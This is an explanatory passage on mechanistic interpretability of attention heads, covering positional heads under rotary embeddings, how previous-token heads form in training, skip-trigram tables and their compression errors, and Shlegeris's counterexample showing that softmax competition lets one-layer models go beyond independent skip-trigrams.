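
A head without position information can't be a previous-token head or a diagonal head. Suppose the text is BOS followed by the same word twice. Both copies of the word have the same key, so they get the same score and the same attention weight. BOS always gets some attention, so each copy gets less than half. At the second copy, a previous-token head would have to put nearly all its attention on the first copy, and a diagonal head would have to put nearly all of it on the second.

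Barbero and colleagues state this result for one head in isolation and claim nothing about sequences of heads. It applies to a first layer, where the two copies start with identical vectors. In a deeper model without position encodings, earlier heads could give the two copies different vectors, because the second copy has one more token to attend to than the first. Barbero and colleagues cite an earlier proof that such models can in principle recover positions, although they consider it of limited practical relevance.

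With rotary embeddings, a single head is enough to attend to the previous token. One construction gives every token the same query and the same key, with the key rotated forward by one step. For each frequency $g$, the score between a query at position $i$ and a key at position $j$ is then $|q|^2 \cos(g(i-j-1))$. The previous token scores strictly higher than any other because $\pi$ is irrational, so no nonzero whole number of steps makes a whole number of turns. Lengthening the queries and keys widens the gap between its score and the others, which brings the attention on the previous token arbitrarily close to 1.

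This holds for texts up to some fixed maximum length, provided the vectors can be as long as necessary. With a single frequency, they may have to be very long. In the table above, the token 45 back scores 9.998 against 10 for the previous token. For the previous token to get 99 times as much attention, the multiplier would have to rise from 10 to about 29,000. Gemma 7B needs pairs no longer than about 10, presumably because each head combines 128 frequencies.

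### Traces in the weights

The rotation matrix $R$ has complex eigenvalues, which are $0.54 \pm 0.84i$ when $\omega k = 1$. A symmetric matrix, which treats a pair of positions the same way in either order, has only real eigenvalues. This suggests a way to spot positional heads from the QK weights alone, much as the eigenvalues of the OV circuit help to spot copying. *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (Li, 2026) tested the idea on seven language models. It divided the sum of the sizes of the eigenvalues' imaginary parts by the sum of the sizes of the eigenvalues, which gives 0.84 for the example and 0 for any symmetric matrix. It then checked where each model's five strongest previous-token heads ranked by this measure among all the model's heads.

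| Model | How position enters | Median percentile of the five heads |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | learned position vectors | 21 |
| OPT-1.3B | learned position vectors | 23 |
| GPT-Neo-1.3B | learned position vectors | 14 |
| BLOOM-1b1 | a bias on the scores that favours nearby tokens (ALiBi) | 26 |
| Pythia-410m | rotary, on a quarter of each head's dimensions | 89 |
| Pythia-1.4B | rotary, on a quarter of each head's dimensions | 85 |
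| Llama-3-8B | rotary, on all dimensions | 79 |

The separation is perfect, but seven models aren't very strong evidence. A random relabelling would separate them this cleanly one time in 35, and only one model uses ALiBi. Calling the previous-token heads in the rotary models "rotational" could also mislead, because they score about the same on this measure as random weights, which score about 0.61. These heads stand out because training pushes most other heads in those models well below that level.

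The result for learned position vectors is compatible with the derivation above, which used a rotation, because a symmetric QK matrix can also produce a previous-token head. Averaging the score for "one back" with the score for "one ahead" gives a symmetric table, and with enough frequencies it has one peak on each side of the current token. The head can't attend to later tokens, so only the peak behind the current token affects its attention. Li similarly explains that with learned vectors, a head can match adjacent positions much as it would match similar content. In BLOOM, the bias is outside the QK weights, so they need no positional structure.

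Li also removed the part of the rotary score that distinguishes behind from ahead, one head at a time, and measured how well each model predicted the second half of a repeated random sequence. That task needs an induction circuit, and a previous-token head performs the circuit's first step. In Pythia-410m, removing this part from the strongest previous-token head raised the loss most, from 0.52 to 2.24. The strongest previous-token head also mattered most in Pythia-1.4B, and the second strongest mattered most in Llama-3-8B. The removal made almost no difference in other clear previous-token heads, perhaps because they duplicate one another.

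The rotational structure isn't necessary. Li trained two-layer attention-only models from scratch while penalising one kind of structure or another, and every version still learned its task but took longer. Models with position vectors normally took 600 steps, but 1,740 if their QK matrices had to be symmetric. So the small models found the directional solution much more easily, even though the large models with learned position vectors ended up with the symmetric one. Li notes that the large models had about a thousand times more data, but no experiment tracks whether a large model moves from the directional solution to the symmetric one during training.

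### How heads learn to look one back

*Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) studies how a head learns to attend to the previous token, using about the simplest setting that allows it. A network with one layer and one head receives a sequence of random tokens and must output, at each position, the token from the position before. The researchers varied the number of training sequences. With ordinary softmax attention, the head spread its attention evenly over the whole sequence when the training set had fewer than about 300 examples. At about 300, its attention shifted abruptly to the previous token and the error dropped.

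The comparison model used linear attention, which leaves out the softmax and uses the scores themselves, divided by the sequence length. It first learned to attend to everything equally, from roughly 100 examples or fewer. The one-back pattern began to show at about 300 examples and was sharp by 800, with no jump in between.

A rough calculation suggests why softmax makes the difference. In a sequence of 25 tokens, even attention gives each token 4%. Raising the previous token's score by 1 increases its share to only about 10%, and reaching 50% requires a score about 3.2 above the others. Large scores need large weights, which training penalises, so a weak version of the pattern adds to the penalty and brings little benefit. In the paper's analysis, even attention and one-back attention are separate local minima of the training objective. More data deepens the one-back minimum, which becomes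 the best solution once it is deeper than the other. Under linear attention, a token's attention weight rises in proportion to its score, so the pattern can grow gradually.

In this simplified setting, the network is given the correct answer at every position as a label, whereas a language model has to learn that attending to the previous token helps predict the next one. The head has no causal mask, so it can attend to later tokens, and the sequence wraps around, so the first position has to output the last token. The mathematics also assumes a very wide network, though standard training closely matched the predictions. The jump appears when comparing networks trained on different amounts of data, so it doesn't directly show what happens during a single training run.

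Li's results for two Pythia models, with 410 and 160 million parameters, fill part of that gap. In both, the head that would become the main previous-token head had a previous-token score of 0.37 at step 512 and 0.95 at step 1,000, out of 143,000 training steps. The change was fast, but the score of 0.37 shows that it wasn't instantaneous. The paper on phase transitions argues that the pattern appears in softmax attention without advance warning. Li's findings agree in one respect, because the eigenvalues didn't reliably identify the future previous-token head before it formed.

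The "copy head" in the subtitle of *Phase Transitions in Attention* is a head that attends one token back, so the term describes the QK circuit, whereas Elhage and colleagues use "copying head" to describe the OV circuit. The terms are easy to confuse because the shift-by-one task requires a head to both attend to the previous token and output it. In the terms used here, that is a previous-token head that also copies. In a language model, there is usually little reason for a head to do both. A one-layer model with such a head would respond to "of the" by raising the probability of another "of", which is rarely right. In a deeper model, a previous-token head can pass the previous token's identity to later heads without promoting that token as a prediction. Across the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, Li found no significant correlation between the spectral measures of the QK circuit and copying in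 the OV circuit.

Heads can learn offsets greater than one in stages. Varre, Yüce and Flammarion (2025), in *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers*, trained a two-layer attention-only model on sequences in which each token depends on the two before it. Each sequence followed its own randomly drawn rule, which the model had to infer from the sequence itself. The first layer's attention scores came from a table indexed by position and did not depend on the tokens, so its two heads could only be positional. At first both heads attended evenly to everything. Later both attended one token back, and finally one moved to two back while the other stayed.

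The error hardly moved between these changes. In a similar run on sequences where each token depended on the three before it, the error at each plateau matched that of a simpler method, such as counting which tokens had followed the current one earlier in the sequence. Varre and colleagues prove that the gradient nearly vanishes at such points, so a small change to any weight makes almost no difference. This happens because the remaining errors average out once the model predicts as well as one token of history allows and the sensitivity of its predictions to each weight depends only on that token. The proof requires very long sequences and very large weights, and it doesn't predict how long a plateau lasts.

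It also doesn't explain why the one-back head forms before the two-back head, since both earlier tokens matter equally in these data. The likely reason is how the second layer uses those tokens. To use one token of history, the second layer attends to positions whose preceding token matches the current token, which requires only a one-back head. To use the token before that, it must compare the token two back from each candidate position with the token one back from the current position. This comparison needs both heads, so a two-back head is of little use until a one-back head exists.

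## What can a table of three-token patterns seem to know?

Copying and positional heads don't account for everything in a one-layer model's tables. Elhage and colleagues also found the skip-trigram "Israel ... K, nes", in which an earlier "Israel" makes "nes" more likely after "K". The pattern makes sense only if you know that Israel's parliament is the Knesset. A model with this entry can correctly continue "Israel's parliament, the K", and someone who saw only the output might conclude that the model knows what the parliament is called.

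The entry that raises "nes" when "K" attends to "Israel" doesn't identify the Knesset as a parliament or specify how it relates to Israel. If "K" attended to "Israel" in "Jordan's parliament, unlike Israel's, is called the K", the head would raise "nes" there too. Answering which country has a Knesset would require a different entry, with a piece of "Knesset" as the source and "Israel" as the next token. Training may well produce both entries, but the table could contain one without the other.

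Elhage and colleagues describe the multiplied-out model as a compressed Chinese room. In the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment, a person who reads no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following written rules, and people outside the room think the person understands the language. A one-layer model has a rule for each combination of tokens, but far too few weights to set each rule separately. This compression causes a characteristic kind of error.

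### Markup, code and web addresses

Many of the most impressive entries depend on how the tokeniser cuts up text. In LaTeX, a language for typesetting mathematics, commands begin with a backslash, as in `\lambda` for the Greek letter. These models' tokeniser didn't merge the backslash with the letters after it, so in a LaTeX document the token after a backslash has to begin a command. The skip-trigram "lambda ... $\\, lambda" then only has to copy a command name that has already appeared. It would work equally well in a nonsensical formula, so it doesn't show that the model has learned the notation, let alone that it follows the mathematics.

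The HTML example works the same way. Web pages use `&nbsp;` for a space where a line must not break, and in the skip-trigram "nbsp ... >&, nbsp" an earlier "nbsp" makes another one more likely after `>&`. The model's output will look like correct HTML. But the skip-trigram contains nothing about what the code does, and it can't produce the first one on a page.

A head can appear to parse a program when it is only matching indentation tokens. The tokeniser collapses a run of spaces into one token, so a single token can show how far a line is indented. Suppose an earlier line of Python begins with eight spaces and the current line with four. An entry linking those two whitespace tokens to "else" would often be right, because a block has probably just ended. The entry would be the same if the eight-space line belonged to another function, or if there were no "if" for the "else" to follow.

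The tables that Transformer Circuits Thread published for the 12-head model contain more examples. These come from the head that pairs "eating" with "drinking":

| Source | Destination | Next token it raises most | Likely origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| left | \ | right (2.77) | LaTeX brackets, `\left( ... \right)` |
| twitter | / | status (3.15) | web addresses of posts |
| .]( | . | eps (2.66) | image files linked after a caption |
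| terms | and | conditions (3.12) | a stock phrase |

The entry in the first row is the same whether or not the bracket has already been closed, so it only resembles bracket matching. The resemblance arises because LaTeX requires a `\right` for every `\left`. In the second row, the address of a post had the form `twitter.com/name/status/number`, where "status" belongs only after the second of three slashes. All three slashes are the same token, so each gives "status" the same support in the table.

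### A word in two pieces

Tokenisers usually attach a space to the start of the word that follows it, so " Ralph", with its space, is one token. At the start of a paragraph or just after an opening quotation mark, there is no space to attach. Common words often have a second token without the space, but rarer ones don't, so the tokeniser splits "Ralph" into "R" and "alph".

Suppose a story has already mentioned " Ralph", and a new paragraph begins with "R". The QK circuit gives "R" a high score for earlier tokens that might be the complete word, including " Ralph", so the head attends from "R" to " Ralph". The OV circuit then raises the logit of "alph", which completes the name. Elhage and colleagues sometimes saw heads that partly specialised in completing words this way.

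The head can follow "R" with "alph" because its weights link " Ralph" to "alph", and training has to put that link there for each name separately. The result resembles the work of an induction head, which would find an earlier occurrence of the name and continue it. "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" describes the behaviour as a special case in which one layer can roughly mimic such a head. Here, though, the earlier text need not contain the token "R" or the token "alph", and the token that came after " Ralph" has no influence. With an invented name, or a random sequence that repeats, the head would have no suitable entry. If the story also had a character called Rowena, whose name split into "R" and "owena", "R" could attend to both names and the head would raise the logits of both endings.

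### Why "keep in mind" brings "keep in bay"

For the source "keep", a full three-token table would have a separate number for every combination of destination and next token. A single head can't store that. With the rest of the text held fixed, its contribution has the form

$$f(a, b, c) = f_1(a, b)\, f_2(a, c)$$

where $a$ is the source, $b$ the destination and $c$ the next token. The first factor is the attention weight, which comes from the QK circuit, and the second is the OV entry. Neither depends on $b$ and $c$ together.

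English has the phrases "keep in mind" and "keep at bay", often with other words after "keep". Suppose "in" gives "keep" 0.75 of its attention and "at" gives it 0.5, and the rest goes to tokens that have no effect on these words. Suppose also that "keep" raises "mind" by 4 and "bay" by 6 when it gets all the attention. The numbers are invented, and multiplying them gives the head's contribution:

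| | *mind* | *bay* |
|---|---|---|
| after *in* (attention 0.75) | +3.0 | +4.5 |
| after *at* (attention 0.5) | +2.0 | +3.0 |

The head raises the two real phrases, "keep in mind" and "keep at bay", by 3 each, but it also raises "keep in bay" by 4.5 and "keep at mind" by 2. For any choice of numbers, the product of the two correct entries equals the product of the two wrong ones (here, 3 × 3 = 4.5 × 2), because both products multiply the same four factors. So if both correct entries stay at 3, making one wrong entry smaller makes the other larger.

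Only differences between logits matter, and the head favours "bay" over "mind" by 1.5 after "in" and by 1 after "at". Because attention weights are never negative, it can't favour one word after "in" and the other after "at". It can still raise both words above the rest of the vocabulary, which is useful whenever "keep" has appeared. Elhage and colleagues think this is probably a good trade for the model overall, though they also call it, in some sense, a bug.

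Such errors are reportedly very common in the expanded weights, and the published tables contain plausible cases. In the head above, the source "back" raises "forth", as in "back and forth". Measured against a special default token, the score for "back" is 31.66 from "and" and 31.03 from "years", so the head also raises "forth" after "years", where it hardly ever belongs. Similarly, "left" raises both "right" and "ixmap", the latter by 1.26. "ixmap" is the end of "pixmap", a graphics programming term, and is useless after a LaTeX backslash.

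Nothing in the weights distinguishes an intended entry from a by-product, so deciding which entries are errors takes outside knowledge. Even the researchers sometimes have to guess. One of their examples links "Lloyd" to "Catherine", and they say only that this likely refers to Catherine Lloyd Burns.

### The direct path can hide the error

The model's prediction depends on the direct path as well as the head, and the direct path can treat "in" and "at" differently. In the table below, "the" stands for all the ordinary words that might follow either preposition.

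| | *mind* | *bay* | *the* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct path from *in* | −1.0 | −5.5 | +2.0 |
| Head, attending to *keep* | +3.0 | +4.5 | 0 |
| **Total after *in*** | **2.0** | **−1.0** | **2.0** |
| Direct path from *at* | −3.0 | −1.0 | +2.0 |
| Head, attending to *keep* | +2.0 | +3.0 | 0 |
| **Total after *at*** | **−1.0** | **2.0** | **2.0** |

After "keep ... in", the model gives "mind" a probability of 49% and "bay" 2.4%. After "keep ... at", the percentages are reversed. So the model gives the right word the higher probability in both places, even though the head alone favours "bay" in both.

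Some of the error remains. Without the head's contribution, "bay" would have a probability of about 0.05% after "in", so attending to "keep" makes it about 46 times more likely. The direct path depends only on the current token, so it can't undo that increase selectively. It lowers "bay" after "in" in every context, including "the van was parked in bay", where "bay" is correct. Attention to another token, perhaps "parked", would have to raise it again.

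A faulty skip-trigram therefore doesn't necessarily lead to a faulty prediction. Elhage and colleagues did not measure how much these errors reduced their models' accuracy. They expected other parts of a larger model to hide the errors partially but not completely, and left that question open too. Larger models may not have a clean set of skip-trigrams to examine. In a 2025 update, Transformer Circuits Thread reported that the patterns carried by attention in real language models ranged continuously from those using one OV dimension, which is enough for a skip-trigram, to those using many.

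### What a second head can repair

A second head can do what the direct path can't, because its effect depends on whether "keep" is present. The first head can attend to "keep" from "in" but hardly at all from "at", and raise only "mind", while the second attends to "keep" from "at" but hardly at all from "in", and raises only "bay". Their contributions then sum to about 3 for each real phrase and about 0 for each wrong one.

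The second head could also correct the first. If it gave "keep" 0.75 of its attention from "in" and almost none from "at", and lowered "bay" by 6 times that attention, it would cancel the unwanted 4.5. Anyone who looked at the second head alone would conclude that "keep" makes "bay" less likely, even though it makes "bay" more likely in "keep at bay".

Each head adds one product to the sum, so a layer with 12 heads has 12 products to cover all the phrases that begin with "keep". In the worst case, exactly reproducing a table with $n$ destinations and $n$ next tokens takes $n$ heads. The direct path helps only with patterns that don't depend on the source. The same 12 heads must also handle every other source token, and a way of dividing the work among them that works for "keep" may not work for "back", so some errors will generally remain.

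### Attention over triplets

Another remedy is to change the attention mechanism. *A Theoretical Study of (Hyper) Self-Attention through the Lens of Interactions* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2025) proposes a layer called HyperAttention. In its third-order form, each score involves the current token and two source tokens instead of one. Softmax turns these scores into weights over pairs of source tokens, and each pair has its own effect on the output.

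One example is "keep the deadline in". An ordinary head that raises the score for "mind" by attending from "in" to "keep" may also raise "bay". With HyperAttention, "in" can attend to "keep" and "deadline" as a pair, and that pair can raise "mind" without raising "bay". The extra word distinguishes the contexts, but the original difficulty remains because the pair's effect doesn't depend on whether the current token is "in" or "at". If "at" attended to the same pair, the score for "mind" would rise after "at" too.

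The design does allow a more direct repair, because one member of the pair can be the current token. The pair "keep" and "in" can then make "mind" more likely, while "keep" and "at" make "bay" more likely, without a third word. In practice, the layer compresses its pair table, just as ordinary heads compress their tables, so it can't set every combination independently.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu support their claim about skip-trigrams by argument. Their experiments instead measured how well models with one layer and one attention head, reading 256 tokens at a time, predict web text in general. They measured this as perplexity. A perplexity of 62 means the model predicts about as well as if it were choosing evenly among 62 tokens.

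| Attention layer | Perplexity (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.28 |
| Several pairwise scores multiplied together | 60.22 |
| Triplets, with shared weights | 51.26 |
| Triplets, with separate weights | 48.50 |

The version with shared weights had as many parameters as the ordinary model, and its perplexity was 18% lower. Multiplying several scores for the same pair of tokens helped much less, which suggests that most of the gain came from considering three tokens at once. But many kinds of three-token interaction could produce that gain, and perplexity doesn't show whether errors like "keep in bay" became rarer. All the models had a feed-forward layer, so they weren't attention-only.

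Triplet heads need much more computation than ordinary heads. At the end of a 256-token text, an ordinary head compares the current token with 256 sources, while a triplet head compares it with 32,896 pairs of sources. At 2,048 tokens, the length that Elhage and colleagues' models could handle, there are about 2.1 million pairs. Doubling the length of a text multiplies the total work by about eight, compared with four for ordinary attention. The experiment kept the training data and, for the shared version, the number of parameters the same, but not the amount of computation, so it doesn't show whether the extra computation would have been better used for more ordinary heads or a second layer.

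Ustaomeroglu and Qu also describe a shortcut that, without softmax, rearranges the sums so that computation grows only in proportion to the length of the text. With softmax, the shortcut requires an approximation, and the accuracy guarantee they cite holds only when the entries of the queries and keys are small. Heads that concentrate on one token among thousands need large scores, so the guarantee may not cover the sharpest attention patterns. The triplet models in the experiment didn't use the shortcut.

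## What happens when tokens compete for a head's attention?

In the examples with "keep", the rest of the head's attention went to tokens that had no effect. In real text, many source tokens have effects, and they share a fixed amount of attention, so when one gets more, the others get less. This competition lets a one-layer model compute things that no list of independent skip-trigrams can express.

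Elhage and colleagues write that one-layer attention-only models can be understood as an ensemble of a bigram model and several skip-trigram models. Taken literally, this means that for a given current token, each earlier token adds its own fixed amount to the logits, whatever else is in the text. *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (2022) comes close to this literal reading when it calls skip-trigrams the operation that these models "are known to perform". The paper's argument depends little on that description, which it uses only to explain how a model predicts repeated names such as "Dursley". But Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher who had at first taken Elhage and colleagues' claim literally, showed in 2023 that the literal reading is false.

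### Four strings

His counterexample is a language with four strings: ACQT, ADQF, BCQF and BDQT. The model has to predict the fourth letter from the first three. After A, the letter C means T and D means F. After B, it is the other way round. The current token is always Q, so the direct path doesn't help.

Two heads can solve this. Shlegeris sets the extreme attention scores to 100,000 and −100,000, but 10 and −10 are enough. The sizes of the OV effects below are also chosen for illustration.

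| Source token | Head 1: score from Q | Head 1: effect | Head 2: score from Q | Head 2: effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −10 | none | 10 | none |
| B | 10 | none | −10 | none |
| C | 0 | T +5 | 0 | F +5 |
| D | 0 | F +5 | 0 | T +5 |
| Q | −10 | none | −10 | none |

On ACQ, the exponentials of head 1's scores are 0.00005, 1 and 0.00005, so C gets 99.99% of the head's attention and the head raises T by 5. On BCQ, B's exponential is about 22,026, so C's share falls to 0.005% even though its score hasn't changed, and the head adds almost nothing to T. Head 2 does the same with A and B swapped.

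| Text | Head 1 attends to | Head 1 adds | Head 2 attends to | Head 2 adds | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACQ | C | T +5 | A | nothing | T |
| ADQ | D | F +5 | A | nothing | F |
| BCQ | B | nothing | C | F +5 | F |
| BDQ | B | nothing | D | T +5 | T |

If T and F are the only serious candidates, the model gives the right one a probability of 99.3% every time.

No sum of single-token effects can do this. Let $g$ be the logit of T minus the logit of F, and suppose it is a constant $c$ plus one number for the first letter and one for the second. Then

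$$g(AC) + g(BD) = a_A + a_B + b_C + b_D + 2c = g(AD) + g(BC)$$

The task requires both terms on the left to be positive and both on the right to be negative, so the two sides can't be equal. Such a sum can get three of the four strings right, but only by being badly wrong on the other one. Measured by log loss, the usual training objective, its average over the four strings is never better than tossing a coin. (Shlegeris's own proof, for which he credits help from Paul Christiano, uses the equivalent fact that no straight line separates the two classes.)

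The letters A and B have no entries in either head's OV table, but changing A to B in ACQ still changes the prediction from T to F because it changes which tokens the heads attend to. If we freeze the attention weights recorded on ACQ and make the same change, the prediction stays at T. The frozen model is linear and easy to read, but it doesn't capture the first letter's effect.

### Why the example needs two heads

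When B takes attention away from C and D, the attention on each falls by the same proportion, because the ratio between the two depends only on C's and D's own scores. So within one head, B can weaken the other letters' effects but can't reverse them.

This can be made exact. Write $w_j$ for the exponential of source $j$'s score, $d_k$ for the direct path's contribution to next token $k$, and $o_{jk}$ for the OV entry. With one head, the logit of $k$ is

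$$d_k + \frac{\sum_j w_j\, o_{jk}}{\sum_j w_j} = \frac{\sum_j w_j\,(d_k + o_{jk})}{\sum_j w_j}$$

The denominator is positive and the same for every next token, so the numerator alone determines how the next tokens rank. The numerator is a sum with one term per source token. A one-head model therefore always ranks the next tokens the same way some list of skip-trigrams would, and competition changes only the model's confidence. This argument doesn't hold for two heads, because each has a different denominator.

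Longer patterns would handle the four strings, since "A, C ... Q, T" can be a four-token entry. But Shlegeris argues that for patterns of any fixed length, a one-layer model with enough heads and a large enough vocabulary can compute something those patterns can't express, because softmax makes each attention score depend on all the others.

Shlegeris also suggests how this might matter in a language model. A head could attend to nouns in news articles and make related nouns more likely as the next token. Some of the same words appear in Python files, where those associations would be unhelpful. If the head gives Python keywords very high attention scores and adds nothing when it attends to them, a single keyword is enough to suppress the head's noun associations. Someone searching the OV table for large entries would overlook the keywords, since their entries are close to zero. Shlegeris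 doesn't claim that any model does this, only that nobody should rule it out without checking.

### Other ways to depart from the table

Neel Nanda, one of Elhage's co-authors, replied with a list of things he presumed one-layer models do besides plain skip-trigrams. He called it a quick brainstorm and gave no measurements. A bigger table would account for some items, but others depend on tokens competing for a head's attention.

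"Keep" should make "mind" more likely after "in" only when "keep" is nearby. A head can do this by lowering each token's score in proportion to its distance. Suppose "keep" starts with a score of 6 and loses 0.5 per token of distance, while the BOS marker stays at 3. In "keep that in", "keep" is two tokens back and gets 88% of the attention. Twenty tokens back, it gets 0.09%. When no suitable word is nearby, most of the attention goes to BOS.

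Some attention patterns don't depend on the current token. Nanda gives the example of the ending "'t", which is little help by itself in predicting the next token, because "can't" and "don't" lead to different continuations. A previous-token head can pick up "can" or "don" and adjust the prediction without any special link to "'t". Neither this nor decay with distance poses much of a problem for the literal reading, because Shlegeris's definition already lets an earlier token's effect depend on its position. Both fit into a sum of single-token effects if we ignore how the attention weights are normalised.

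One pattern can also block another, as B blocks C in the four strings. Nanda calls such patterns hierarchical skip-trigrams. The head attends to a high-scoring source token when it is present and to a lower-scoring one otherwise.

A head could also detect what kind of text the model is reading. Books, encyclopaedia articles and program code differ greatly in which words are common. Tokens such as "yield", "return" or a line break followed by two tabs are strong signs of Python. The head could attend to them from any current token and make tokens that are common in code more likely. This resembles a large set of skip-trigrams, but one "return" is already good evidence and a tenth adds little. The total effect should therefore level off, which is possible because attention saturates.

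### Counting copies

Suppose a text contains $n$ copies of a token A, and only A and BOS have scores high enough to matter. If A scores $a$ and BOS scores $b$, the copies together get a share of

$$\frac{n\,e^{a}}{n\,e^{a} + e^{b}} = \frac{n}{n + e^{\,b-a}}$$

Nanda compares a head where BOS scores 0 and A scores 10 with one where BOS scores 5 and A scores 0. The middle column below shows a case in between.

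| Copies of A | BOS 0, A 10 | BOS 2, A 0 | BOS 5, A 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.995% | 11.9% | 0.67% |
| 2 | 99.998% | 21.3% | 1.33% |
| 5 | 99.999% | 40.4% | 3.26% |
| 10 | over 99.999% | 57.5% | 6.31% |
| 100 | over 99.999% | 93.1% | 40.3% |

In the first case, one copy of A takes nearly all the attention and more copies make no difference, so the head only detects whether A is present. In the last case, ten copies get 9.4 times as much attention as one, so the head is close to counting, although the growth has slowed noticeably by a hundred copies. Counting also needs large OV entries. When one copy gets 0.67% of the attention, its OV entry must be about 150 to raise a logit by 1.

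A table of skip-trigrams must either add an effect for every copy of a repeated source, which matches the last column, or add a single effect for the source's presence, which matches the first. Nanda expects real heads to fall somewhere in the middle, where neither version fits. The size of $b - a$ determines which case applies, so you can't tell from the A entry or the BOS entry alone.

Friedman and colleagues found something like counting in the first layer of GPT-2 small, where one component of a head's output tends to be stronger when the word "games" has appeared several times. They also cite a construction in which a head compares two counts. The head attends equally to every bracket and averages their values, which are 1 for an opening bracket and −1 for a closing bracket. Three opening brackets and one closing bracket therefore give (3 − 1)/4, or 0.5. The result is positive whenever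 more brackets have opened than closed. This is closer to real bracket matching than the LaTeX entry "left ... \\, right", but it still ignores the order of the brackets.

### What small trained models do with competition

The four-string model was built by hand. Shlegeris thought ordinary training would find it fairly easily, and two studies of toy models give some support, though on different tasks.

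In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023), Jermyn, Olah and Henighan studied when and how models spread patterns across several heads, and their experiment also bears on the "keep in bay" problem. They trained small one-layer models on random sequences in which certain skip-trigrams were unusually common. These skip-trigrams shared a source but needed different continuations, such as "0 ... 1, 4" and "0 ... 2, 5". When there were more of them than heads, the models spread each one over at least two heads. The researchers didn't yet understand how the models did this.

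Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023) gives the answer for a simpler model. Two heads are enough for a large number of such skip-trigrams, with zero loss. Applied to "keep", and with an invented effect size of 3, the method works like this:

| Text | Head 0 attends to | Head 0 adds | Head 1 attends to | Head 1 adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| keep ... in | in | mind +3 | keep | nothing | mind +3 |
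| keep ... at | at | bay +3 | keep | nothing | bay +3 |
| in, without keep | in | mind +3 | in | mind −3 | 0 |
| at, without keep | at | bay +3 | at | bay −3 | 0 |

Head 0 always acts as if "keep" had appeared. Head 1 cancels head 0's output unless "keep" is present and draws head 1's attention away, and the phrase "keep in bay" gets no support from the heads.

The previous section counted only what heads add when they attend to "keep", and by that count more phrases needed more heads. This method avoids that limit because both heads can attend to the current token, and the OV entries for "in" and "at" can differ. However, it requires the phrases to share one source. If the model also had to learn "leave ... in peace", head 0 would raise both "mind" and "peace" after "in", and either "keep" or "leave" would stop the cancellation of both.

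Here too, reading the weights one entry at a time is misleading. The OV effect of "keep" is zero in the head that attends to it, so a search for large entries would miss "keep ... in, mind", the skip-trigram the model has learned. Anthropic notes that models trained on the task don't separate the two roles this cleanly, because each head handles some of the skip-trigrams. Anthropic also asks readers to treat these notes like preliminary results from a lab meeting.

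The forum post *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* describes a different use of competition. Each input contains two signal tokens, numbers from 1 to 4, mixed with irrelevant tokens and followed by a 0. At the 0, the model has to output a token that stands for the pair. A one-layer model with two heads learned the task perfectly. Each head ranked the signals in a strict order and gave nearly all its attention to the highest-ranked one present. One head's order was 2, 3, 4, 1, and the other's was the reverse, 1, 4, 3, 2.

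If the signals are 3 and 4, the first head attends to 3. It would have attended to a 2 if there were one, so the pair can't contain a 2, and the head raises only the pairs 3-1, 3-3 and 3-4. The second head attends to 4, which rules out a 1, and raises 4-2, 4-3 and 4-4. Only 3-4 is raised by both heads. So the attended token carries information about tokens the head isn't attending to.

This task doesn't require competition, however. A single head with at least four value dimensions can solve it by adding single-token effects. It attends equally to all the signals, and each signal raises the score of every pair that contains it, with a little extra for the pair made of that signal twice. In the post, the reversed orders were still by far the more common outcome with two heads, so training can produce competition even where addition would work. A commenter on *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention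 Head Superposition* speculates that the Anthropic researchers failed to recognise their own model's algorithm at first because they were thinking in skip-trigrams.

### Is it still a skip-trigram model?

Chris Olah, who led the work on the original framework, accepted the counterexample but not the conclusion that skip-trigrams are the wrong description. He sees the behaviour as competition between skip-trigrams. The QK entry measures how strongly a head tends to apply a skip-trigram, and when several are available, the one with the highest entry can crowd out the rest.

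Olah compared this to proteins, while warning that he knows little molecular biology. Each protein has a binding affinity, a tendency to bind to certain others, and one with a higher affinity can occupy a site and block another from binding there. Affinities still describe proteins correctly, as long as one remembers that they interact. Olah added that he had known skip-trigrams compete for attention but hadn't realised this could produce behaviour like that of the four strings. He explained that the phrase "independent skip-trigram models" meant that the heads are independent of one another, not that the skip-trigrams are.

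Elhage and colleagues partly support Shlegeris. They state in a footnote that the attention pattern depends on all the available source tokens, and they conclude only that an attention layer is "mostly" a generalised linear model. But they also write that one can "simply read off" skip-trigrams from the two tables, and that every parameter is now understandable in context. Shlegeris objects most to the claim about parameters. He takes understanding a parameter to mean knowing its role without looking up the others, and in the four-string model we can't interpret C's score of 0 until we know that B scores 10 and A scores −10.

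Nobody now disputes that the logit equation is exact, or that a literal sum of skip-trigrams is not equivalent to it. The binding analogy is good, but it also supports Shlegeris's point, since we can't tell from a list of affinities what will bind unless we know which proteins are present. The two still disagree about whether such a list counts as understanding, and about how far we can interpret weights without knowing the data, which a later section covers.

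### How good is the approximation?

Competition might still be rare enough in practice for skip-trigrams to describe language models well. Participants in REMIX, a research programme on interpretability, investigated this. In Shlegeris's summary, bigrams and skip-trigrams together describe the model "somewhat but not excellently". He gave no figures.

The most relevant later measurement is by Friedman and colleagues, who trained a sparse autoencoder on the output of each head in GPT-2 small to break it into many features, only a few of them active at once. They then tried to predict when each feature is active from a list of two-part rules. A rule applies if the current token is of the right kind and the right kind of source appears anywhere before it. The rule ignores the rest of the text, so it is like a skip-trigram without competition, except that it predicts a feature instead of the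 next token. About 100 rules were enough to describe most features well, though the fit was worse in higher layers.

That result probably overstates how well the rules work. The positive examples were the texts where a feature was most active, and the negative ones were random texts where it was inactive. Random texts rarely contain the right source and the right current token together with something that blocks them. As the researchers acknowledge, the test therefore provides little evidence about how the rules perform on texts that look as if they should activate the feature but don't.

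They looked for blocking separately by taking each feature's strongest rule and searching for a distractor, another source that gets a higher attention score from the same current token and lowers the feature's activation. One first-layer feature responds to "com" after "://", at the end of a web address. It is active on an address at cnbc.com but not on twitter.com. The attention score from "com" to "twitter" is 0.097, compared with 0.079 to "://". The direct effect of "twitter" on the feature is only −0.007, compared with +0.119 for "://", so "twitter" seems to suppress the feature mainly by taking attention away from "://", much as B does in the four strings.

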